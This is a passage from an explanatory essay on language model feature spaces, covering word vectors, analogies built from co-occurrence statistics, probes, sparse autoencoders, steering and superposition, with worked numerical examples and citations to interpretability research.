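# Language model feature spaces as vector representations of human knowledge, and whether they contain unexplored regions

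## The vector spaces inside and around a language model

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next word is in a given text. It computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training arranges them so that texts with related meanings tend to get related vectors. Researchers have matched many directions among the vectors to properties people already have words for, such as the language of a passage or whether a review is favourable. A *feature* is a property whose value a researcher can read from the model's vectors, and a *feature space* is a vector space that represents such properties. Because the models learn from an enormous body of human writing, a feature space represents what people have written down, though parts of it may correspond to nothing anyone has written.

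### Vectors and similarity

A vector of three numbers fixes a point in ordinary space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, build such vectors by counting. They take a word's occurrences in Wikipedia and count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear close by:

- cherry = (442, 8, 2)
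- digital = (5, 1683, 1670)
- information = (5, 3982, 3325)

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For "cherry" and "information" that is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716, and for "digital" and "information" it is about 12.3 million. The *length* of a vector, $|v|$, is the square root of its dot product with itself.

As a measure of similarity the raw dot product has a flaw, which is that it favours long vectors. "Digital" has a dot product of only 5.6 million with itself, so by this measure "digital" would resemble "information" more than it resembles "digital". The counts for "information" are simply bigger. Dividing by both lengths removes the effect and leaves the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

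$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

*Cosine similarity* is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for "cherry" and "information" have a cosine similarity of 0.018, while those for "digital" and "information" have one of 0.996.

The same formulas work for vectors with any number of coordinates, but in a neural network the coordinates don't come with names. Word2vec, a 2013 program that learns word vectors from running text, produces vectors of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear interpretation on its own. It also gives each word exactly one vector, so "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device share a point. Current language models can give a word more than one vector.

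### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models according to *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). An example input is the fragment "and thanks for all the", used in the university lecture *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics* (Heintz, 2026).

The model's software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector it learned in training, called the *token embedding*. At this stage, "the" has the same embedding as in any other text.

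Each of the five vectors then starts a *residual stream*, a running vector at its own position in the text, and every layer of the network adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from the earlier positions, weighted by how relevant the layer computes each of them to be, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward part looks at one position alone and adds a vector that depends only on what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$:

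$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After any layer, the residual stream is the token embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which also explains that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. If the residual stream has meaningful parts, they are directions, and a direction usually involves many coordinates.

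An *activation* is the vector at one token position and one layer. Activations have a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, so the five-word fragment would give 160 activations, not counting the token embeddings.

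Attention only runs backwards, which means that the last position is the only one with access to the whole fragment. The model makes its prediction there. It rescales the final vector and takes its dot product with one learned vector per vocabulary item, which yields a score $s_w$ for every possible next token $w$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}$$

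In Heintz's illustration, "fish" has a probability of 0.70, "memories" 0.10 and "support" 0.05. "Fish" is seven times as likely as "memories", which corresponds to a gap of about 1.95 between their scores. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. By the last layer, the vector at "the" has little to do with the word "the". In "she quietly closed the", the same token would start from the same embedding but end with a different vector.

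### Four spaces that share a name

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reasonably defines "the latent space" as the family of hidden-state spaces inside a model, through which a text traces a path. In practice, though, writers use the phrase for at least four different things.

*Token embeddings* are the vectors at a language model's input. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a finite set of points, one per vocabulary item, in a space that often has 4,096 dimensions. Nearly all of that space must be empty because the vocabulary is finite, so finding an empty spot between two token embeddings is not a discovery.

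There are far more *activations*, because each depends on the token and everything before it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible texts of five tokens, and each text has its own set of activations at every layer.

Researchers use a second network, the sparse autoencoder explained below, to describe an activation as a *list of feature values*. This list is much longer than the activation's 4,096 unnamed numbers, but most of its entries are zero, and each nonzero entry measures how strongly a candidate feature is present. The list depends on how the researchers trained the autoencoder, and the language model itself never computes it.

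*Text embeddings* are vectors used for search. An embedding model condenses a whole sentence or document into one vector, often by averaging over its tokens, and a search engine ranks documents by their cosine similarity to a query. Embeddings and activations serve different purposes, so different information is useful in each. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes one group that improved multilingual search by removing the components of text embeddings that encode a document's language. Another group strengthened that same information in a chat model's activations to control the language of its answers.

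Findings about one of these spaces do not apply to another without further argument. Theorems about which internal states a prompt can produce concern activations, as do experiments that push a model into states no text produces. Claims about unnamed features concern lists of feature values and the activations from which those values are computed. Searches for gaps in the scientific literature mostly use text embeddings. An empty region between the embeddings of published papers depends on the papers and the embedding model, so it is not evidence of an unused idea inside a chatbot.

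### Weights and activations

A model's *weights* are the numbers in its token embeddings and in the matrices of every layer. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed afterward. Activations exist only while the model processes a text. When people say that a language model contains knowledge, they usually mean that its weights do.

The feed-forward part of a layer shows how weights and activations divide the work. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it (with some details left out) as a sum over units $u$:

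$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_u g(h \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Here $k_u$ is a pattern and $v_u$ is a vector to add when the pattern matches; both are weights. The function $g$ turns the match between the pattern and the current activation $h$ into a number. Some researchers compare this to a key-value memory. The stored pairs are the same for every text, but the number $g(h \cdot k_u)$ depends on the current text.

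A fact can therefore be stored in the weights without appearing in a given activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that the most direct path through a transformer, from token embedding to output scores, tends to capture pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The weights responsible are still present when the model processes a soup recipe, but the activations need not contain any trace of the name. An activation represents the current text, including what the model has inferred about it. Researchers usually study what the weights store by running many texts through the model and examining the activations, so what they find depends on the texts they chose. Lamsiyah and colleagues list limited text coverage as one of several separate reasons a search for a feature can fail, and cite work that had to sample specialised text to find rare concepts.

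### In what sense the knowledge is human

Language models learn from human writing without anyone labeling examples. The next word in the text serves as the correct answer, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives that word a higher probability. This can teach a model about meaning because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an observation linguists made in the 1950s that is known as the *distributional hypothesis*. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes over rice and has leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. Word2vec also learns from context, in small steps. Given "apricot jam", it moves the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" closer together and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of randomly chosen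 words such as "Tolstoy".

In this way, a model learns knowledge as it appears in text, with the emphasis that writers gave it. The 442 in the vector for "cherry" reflects how often people mention pie when they mention cherries, whereas a botanist might describe cherries with other coordinates. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, found that many of the features in one of its feature lists concern programming, and thinks this likely reflects the training data.

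A model trained on human text can learn things that no person has stated, because a regularity can run through millions of documents without any of their writers noticing it. This affects how "feature" should be defined. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers typically use the term for a property of the input that humans can interpret, but they note an argument by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that it should also cover properties humans cannot interpret. The broader definition is better here because the narrow one would settle by definition whether a model can have concepts that people lack.

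### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation. To build one for sentiment, researchers collect activations on positive and negative sentences and fit a direction $u$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{positive} \mid h) = \sigma(u \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

comes out high for the positive ones, and then they test it on sentences it has not seen. A probe finds only what its builders thought to look for. High accuracy also falls short of showing that the model uses the information: as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it establishes a correlation between activations and labels.

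A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary $D$:

$$z = f(W h + c), \qquad \hat h = b + D z$$

The vector $z$ is the list of feature values, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. A common training objective is to minimise $|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, averaged over many activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) specifies that $z$ has far more entries than $h$ has dimensions, which fits the superposition hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts on which it is large. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis that needs testing on new texts. This caution is justified because, in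 several settings, sparse autoencoders trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study in which the reconstruction missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

*Steering* changes an activation while the model runs. In the simplest form researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector $v$:

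$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Subtracting a multiple of the sentiment direction, for instance, is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. With a sparse autoencoder, one can change the feature values from $z$ to $z'$ and add the decoded difference to the original vector, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$. This preserves the part of $h$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Steering, unlike probing, tests cause and effect, but its results need careful interpretation. The model might never produce the new vector $h'$ from text, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the answer through a route the model had not been using before.

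The question is whether the spaces that language models learn from human writing contain regions people have not explored, in any of the several senses of "unexplored". If such regions exist, two further questions are whether a prompt or an intervention can reach them and whether they contain anything useful.

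## How relations between concepts become directions

Word2vec learns word vectors only from which words occur near each other, but the offset from "man" to "woman" is similar to the offset from "king" to "queen". The offsets from countries to their capitals are also similar to one another, as are those from verbs to their past tenses. Word2vec picks up these regularities from the statistics of text without being designed to. Word vectors are simple enough to analyse mathematically, so they show more clearly than a large model does how a relation between concepts can become a direction.

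### From word counts to an analogy

Under the distributional hypothesis, a word's neighbours are a clue to its meaning. Raw co-occurrence counts make poor use of that clue, since common words have high counts with nearly everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for frequency by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

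$P(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring word pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$, and $P(i)$ is the share of all words that are $i$. PMI is zero when two words occur independently and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) gives "politics" and "cereal" as a pair whose PMI is probably negative.

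Suppose a language has just four words, and a text in that language contains 1,600 neighbouring pairs:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 192 | 128 | 48 | 32 |
| queen | 128 | 192 | 32 | 48 |
| man | 48 | 32 | 192 | 128 |
| woman | 32 | 48 | 128 | 192 |

Each word accounts for a quarter of the total, so chance alone would put 100 pairs in every cell. The invented numbers follow a model from *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), which treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. In this example, agreeing on royalty multiplies the count by 1.6 and disagreeing multiplies it by 0.4. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty but not on gender, so their count is 100 × 1.6 × 0.8 = 128.

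Dividing each count by 100 and taking the natural logarithm gives the PMI vectors:

- king = (0.652, 0.247, −0.734, −1.139)
- queen = (0.247, 0.652, −1.139, −0.734)
- man = (−0.734, −1.139, 0.652, 0.247)
- woman = (−1.139, −0.734, 0.247, 0.652)

Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives exactly the vector for "queen". The first coordinate is 0.652 − 1.139 + 0.734 = 0.247, and the other three are 0.652, −1.139 and −0.734. This works because the logarithm turns the product of a royalty factor and a gender factor into a sum, so subtracting "man" from "woman" cancels everything except gender. On the raw counts, the same arithmetic gives (176, 144, −16, 96), which is slightly closer to "king" than to "queen".

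Four numbers per word are more than this language needs. *Factorising* the PMI matrix means finding shorter vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries, and here two numbers are enough:

- king = (0.83, −0.45)
- queen = (0.83, 0.45)
- man = (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.45)

The dot product of any two of these vectors equals the PMI of the corresponding words plus 0.24. The words sit at the corners of a rectangle, with royalty along one side and gender along the other. Levy and Goldberg proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that a common version of word2vec implicitly factorises a matrix of this kind, with every PMI value shifted by a single constant. Word2vec never builds the matrix, but its training pushes the dot products toward the matrix's entries.

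### The analogy test and its flaw

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, wrote 19,544 questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?". Of these, 8,869 concern meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 concern grammar, such as comparatives and plurals. To answer the example above, they computed woman − man + king and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. They used the same method for the other questions. Only exact matches counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. Skip-gram, one of the two word2vec architectures, answered 55 percent of the meaning questions and 59 percent of the grammar questions correctly. An older recurrent network trained on the same 320 million words answered 9 and 36 percent correctly. Guessing at random from the 82,000-word vocabulary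 would score close to zero.

Those results made the analogies famous, but the search excluded the three words in the question, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mention only in parentheses. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words as answers, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in this example) in 93 percent of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5 percent. A difference like the one between "woman" and "man" is usually too small to make any other word nearer than "king".

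When the words in an analogy question are excluded as answers, the method can return the right word even if the space doesn't encode the relation. For plurals, it often succeeds just because "bananas" is the nearest neighbour of "banana". Linzen ignored the other two words, returned the nearest neighbour of the starting word, and still got 70 percent of the plurals right. Moving in the *opposite* direction from the one the analogy calls for got 45 percent. Over all categories, the standard method scored 60 percent, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour method and 29 points more than a search for the word closest to both "king" and "woman". Those margins are better evidence for consistent directions than the 60 percent score itself.

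Linzen also reversed the questions. Going from cities to states worked 69 percent of the time, but going from states to cities worked only 17 percent. A state has many cities, so no single arrow could work equally well in both directions. This explanation is harder to apply to capitals, because each country normally has only one, yet reversing the questions about well-known capitals still reduced the score from 90 to 53 percent.

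*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) points out that the regularities may exist even if the test for them is faulty. The difference vectors can instead be compared directly, without looking for the nearest word. They are more similar between pairs with the same relation than between unmatched pairs, but even vectors for the same relation are typically closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The rectangle in the four-word example is therefore an idealisation. In real word vectors, the direction of a relation is an average over many difference vectors that point in quite different directions.

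### Deriving the geometry from word statistics

Real vocabularies do not fit in two dimensions, and vectors with too few dimensions to reproduce every entry of the PMI matrix can only approximate it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, used 200 numbers for each of 10,000 words from Wikipedia. When they chose vectors by least squares so that the dot products came closest to the PMI matrix, they got 8.4 percent of the analogy questions right, compared with 68.0 percent using word2vec. (The scoring excludes the question words as possible answers, so the percentages are useful only for comparing methods.) The least-squares fit does worse because it uses too much of its capacity on pairs of words that almost never occur together, whose PMI approaches minus infinity.

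The same team solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec exactly. The approximation factorises a different matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)\right)}$$

For weak associations, $M_{ij}$ is nearly equal to PMI, but it can never fall below −2. Factorising the matrix $M$ directly, without training, gives vectors that score 66.3 percent. So a word's position in the space depends, to a good approximation, only on co-occurrence statistics and a few settings.

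During training, the approximation learns one direction at a time, starting with the strongest pattern in the statistics. On Wikipedia, the first three directions correspond to biography, government and geography, while the words closest to the hundredth no longer suggest any topic. A relation such as verb tense is represented by a combination of a few strong directions, several of them related to history or change over time, rather than by a direction of its own. Its difference vectors also contain noise that varies from verb to verb. Adding dimensions improves the signal at first, but then the noise starts to dominate. This noise explains why individual difference vectors are so far from parallel even when their average is informative.

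Korchinski and colleagues address why the statistics contain such relations. In their model, with any number of attributes, analogies hold exactly for PMI as long as the attributes act independently. Real words violate this assumption, and some, such as "bank", have several unrelated meanings. The geometry is nevertheless robust. In one experiment, the researchers deleted from the Wikipedia statistics every direct co-occurrence of the word pairs that exemplify a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and accuracy on that relation barely changed. This is because thousands of other words still co-occur differently with masculine and feminine words, and the deleted entries are few by comparison. With 12 attributes, for example, the deletion changes the matrix by an amount of order $\sqrt{2^{12}} = 64$, while the patterns that support the analogies have a strength of order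 $2^{12} = 4096$.

In a second experiment, the researchers deleted words. Twelve yes-or-no attributes allow 4,096 combinations, and they kept a random 15 percent as the vocabulary, leaving roughly 3,500 combinations without a word. Analogies still worked, even when the researchers also added noise. The remaining words are enough to determine the attribute directions, which in turn determine a position for every missing combination. A space learned from text can therefore contain well-defined positions for things that no word names. But these positions are combinations of familiar attributes, so an empty one need not involve any concept that people lack.

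Attributes that are either present or absent cannot describe years or places. For these, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a different assumption: the association between two years in text depends only on the interval between them. Measurements on text support this, with an association that fades roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The principal components of the resulting vectors, meaning the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, are then waves along the timeline. The first is slow and each later one is faster and weaker. A component with frequency $k_n$ has amplitude

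$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far apart two years can be and still attract each other. Historical years therefore lie on a gently rippling curve, and months, which repeat, lie on a loop. The researchers found these shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, they computed patterns from the distances between states on a map and found similar ones in word vectors, text embeddings and a language model's activations.

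As with the analogies, the geometry doesn't depend on the related words appearing together. After the researchers removed all co-occurrences between month names, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which is also a verb). Seasonal words carry enough information to recover the calendar. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A modest number of such words is enough, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, are not enough.

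Word2vec is much simpler than a transformer, so a theory of word2vec may not apply to transformers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly addresses this by analysing a simplified model trained on next-word prediction, in which concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence that language models learn pairwise word statistics before more complicated ones, which would mean that later learning builds on the simple geometry. But their theory does not cover context. When a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months in a language model becomes more circular from layer to layer, and co-occurrence counts alone do not explain how.

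### Concept directions in language models

The output layer of a language model offers a more direct reason to expect concept directions. Since the score of a vocabulary item $w$ is the dot product of the final activation $h$ with that item's output vector $u_w$, the odds between two words depend only on the difference between their output vectors:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

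If the differences queen − king, woman − man and actress − actor all point the same way, a single direction is enough to measure how strongly the model favours the feminine word in any such pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) builds its formal account on pairs like these. It distinguishes a *measuring direction*, used to read the odds of a concept, from a *steering direction*, which is added to $h$ to change those odds without affecting unrelated concepts. For example, adding the steering direction for gender should not switch the language from English to French.

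The measuring and steering directions are generally different vectors because the model's scores do not determine the angles in these spaces. One can apply any invertible linear transformation to the activations, such as a stretch, and undo its effect in the output vectors. All the scores stay the same, but the angles can change. A statement such as "gender is perpendicular to language" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a way to measure angles. Park, Choe and Veitch choose one in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and they estimate it from the spread of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Under this choice, the measuring and steering directions coincide. Their experiments on Meta's Llama 2 largely agreed with the theory for the concepts they tested.

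This account defines a concept through pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, so it is of little use for concepts that no pair of words expresses. It also concerns the last layer, where the output vectors give directions their meaning. The broader *linear representation hypothesis* is that activations are weighted sums of feature directions and that each weight can be recovered linearly. When a model has more features than dimensions, the first part could be true without the second.

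Probes test the hypothesis in earlier layers and for quantities with no obvious word pair. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, historical figures and creative works through Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations. The probes also worked on names they had not been trained on, but did worse when their training data left out whole regions.

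Such a result proves that the coordinates are linearly available in the activations, but not that the model uses them or reasoned about geography to get them. Karkada and colleagues recovered the year with a linear probe from plain word vectors, which involve no attention and no computation over a sentence. They proved that this works because the components are waves of increasing frequency, and a weighted sum of such waves can approximate a straight line, which lets a linear probe reconstruct a position on the timeline. With $r$ components, the bound on the squared error falls roughly as $1/r$ for a timeline and as $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map. Word statistics alone would therefore lead one to expect a date probe to succeed on a language model. To show that the model has done something more, researchers would need to beat the same probe on word vectors, or find information that depends on the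 rest of the sentence.

Some facts need a more flexible operation than adding a fixed arrow. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at relations such as the instrument a musician plays. They took the activation $s$ at the subject's name in a middle layer and the later vector $o$ from which the model predicts the answer, and approximated the computation between them by

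$$o \approx W s + b$$

They estimated the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ for each relation from how the model responds to small changes in $s$ on a few examples. The word2vec analogy is the special case where $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged and $b$ is the arrow. For roughly half of the relations they tested, the approximation predicted the model's answer most of the time. For others, such as a company's chief executive, it mostly failed even where the model answered correctly. A failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, since the model can retrieve it by steps that a single linear map does not capture.

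A causal test goes further than either kind of decoding. Hernandez and colleagues used their map in reverse to calculate how to change $s$ so that $Ws + b$ would correspond to a different answer. When they inserted the change, the model often gave that answer. Such a result shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Few claimed concept directions have the strongest evidence, which combines three results: the information is readable, changing it changes the output as predicted, and removing it while the model processes unedited text damages the behaviour it supposedly supports.

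### World, text or model

Cities that are close on a map tend to have related vectors. This could reflect the Earth's geography, the habits of people who write about it, or some property of neural networks. The studies of word statistics support a combination of the first two, in which geography influences what people write and the text then shapes the vectors. A model trained on text can learn geography only to the extent that writers mention nearby places together, so it would also reproduce the geography of a fictional continent if enough novels described it.

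In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models get larger and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model trains on images and another on text. To test this, they used captioned images and measured how much each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model's space overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's space. The overlap was greater for better language models. They also give a theoretical argument based on PMI. If certain training methods make similarity between vectors equal to PMI, and if pictures and sentences are both complete records of the same underlying events, then both kinds of model end up with the same similarities.

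Huh and colleagues recognise that the second condition is the weak point. A photograph of a concert does not record everything a review does, and no image shows what "I believe in freedom of speech" means. The measured agreement is also modest, peaking at around 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be complete overlap. That is well above what unrelated spaces would produce, but a trend toward more agreement does not establish where it will stop. The models could also be alike because many of them have similar architectures and training data, rather than because they reflect the same reality.

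Agreement between text models is much stronger. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings from one model's space into another's without using any text embedded by both. It learns to map both spaces into a common one and back out. Training aims to make translated vectors hard to distinguish from genuine ones, to recover the original when a vector is translated there and back, and to preserve the distances between texts. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the vectors the target model would have produced. The researchers could also recover some information about the underlying texts, which makes a leaked database of embeddings a privacy risk.

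Vec2vec's success without paired examples is impressive because the method would fail if the spaces were very regular. Twelve evenly spaced months on a perfect circle look the same after a rotation by one month, so nothing would distinguish January from February. Vec2vec can succeed only if the spaces also share irregular details. Still, the spaces may agree simply because embedding models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and there is evidence that word statistics shape the geometry. Vec2vec worked less well when one of the models had learned from images as well as text, although a geometry imposed by the world itself would be most likely to appear in that case.

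On present evidence, the large-scale geometry of these spaces follows mainly from statistics that text models share, and those statistics carry some information about the world. An empty region that appears in several text models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It may still be a gap in what people have written, which would leave open whether anything in the world corresponds to it.

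## How many features a space can hold

The invented four-word language in the previous section needed one dimension for royalty and one for gender. At one dimension per feature, a model with 4,096-dimensional activations would have room for 4,096 features, fewer than the number of words an ordinary English speaker knows. *Superposition* gets around this limit by storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each feature then registers slightly when another one is present, which is called *interference*, and the number of features that fit depends on how much interference the model can tolerate.

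### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. This is possible because random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. If coin flips set each coordinate of a vector to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, the vector has length 1, and the dot product of two such vectors is an average of $d$ random signs. Most of the signs cancel, so the dot product is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which corresponds to an angle about one degree away from perpendicular.

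Much larger overlaps are very rare. As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Since $m$ vectors form fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, the chance that any pair overlaps by that much is below

$$m^2\, e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

If this number is less than 1, some outcome of the coin flips contains no such pair, so a suitable set of vectors exists. This holds for up to roughly $m = e^{d\mu^2/4}$ vectors.

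The *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* generalizes this fact. Any $m$ points can be mapped into a space with on the order of $\log m / \epsilon^2$ dimensions while changing every distance between them by at most a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$. Applying this to $m$ perpendicular vectors of equal length gives $m$ nearly perpendicular vectors in far fewer dimensions.

Packing many directions into a space is useful only if the features can still be told apart after their vectors are added. With more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a sum in many ways. *Compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics that took shape in the 2000s, resolves the ambiguity by assuming that few features are active at once. If at most $k$ of the $m$ feature values are nonzero, a space with on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions is enough to recover all of them exactly. One method is to find,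 among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For a million features with ten active, $k \ln(m/k)$ is about 115, so some constant multiple of 115 dimensions is enough.

### Superposition in small networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce such arrangements. Other researchers had already speculated that neural networks use them, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration. Their network receives a list $x$ of invented features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. It compresses the list into a vector $h$ with fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

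$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T} h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were never zero, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

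The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the network's loss has approximately the form

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - |W_i|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, while the second measures interference, and a purely linear network never benefits from exceeding its number of dimensions. With a ReLU, some interference costs nothing. If only one feature of an opposite pair is active, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon do overlap positively, by $\cos 72° = 0.31$, but a negative offset $b$ can remove small positive readings as well. The network pays for the extra room when features occur together. Two opposite features that are equally active cancel out, and the network loses both.

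Elhage and colleagues also found that the toy network switches abruptly from one arrangement of features to another as features become rarer. Over a wide range of settings, it used almost exactly half a dimension per feature, as happens when two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own unit. But they called it "very unclear" how far the toy results generalise to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to the toy model.

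### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng give separate names to the two parts of the linear representation hypothesis. *Linear representation* is the part about weighted sums:

$$f = Az = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i$$

Here $f$ is the activation, $z$ is the list of feature values and $a_i$, a column of the matrix $A$, is the *representation vector* of feature $i$. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that every feature also has a *probe vector* $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the feature's value. This matters for the model as well as for researchers, because a unit in the next layer begins by taking a dot product. Substituting the sum for $f$ shows what the probe picks up:

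$$b_i \cdot f = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The last sum is the interference. Keeping it small requires each feature's probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *representation* vectors of other features, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both features without error. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which all representation vectors are almost parallel, and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe. Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules this case out. Without such a limit, a small angle between two feature directions is poor evidence that the model confuses the features.

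A pair of opposite features, as in the toy models, shows that linear representation does not imply linear accessibility. Suppose one feature is at +1 on a line and the other at −1, and at most one of them is active at a time. The sign of the activation $f = z_1 - z_2$ shows which feature is active, and its size shows how strongly. But a linear probe for the first feature can only multiply $f$ by a number $b$, which would have to be near 1 to read the first feature accurately and near 0 to ignore the second. The best compromise is $b = 0.5$, which can be wrong by 0.5 in either case.

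The difference becomes large when many features are active. For a fixed tolerance and at most $k$ active features out of $m$, the required dimensions are:

- with non-linear decoding, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ are enough;
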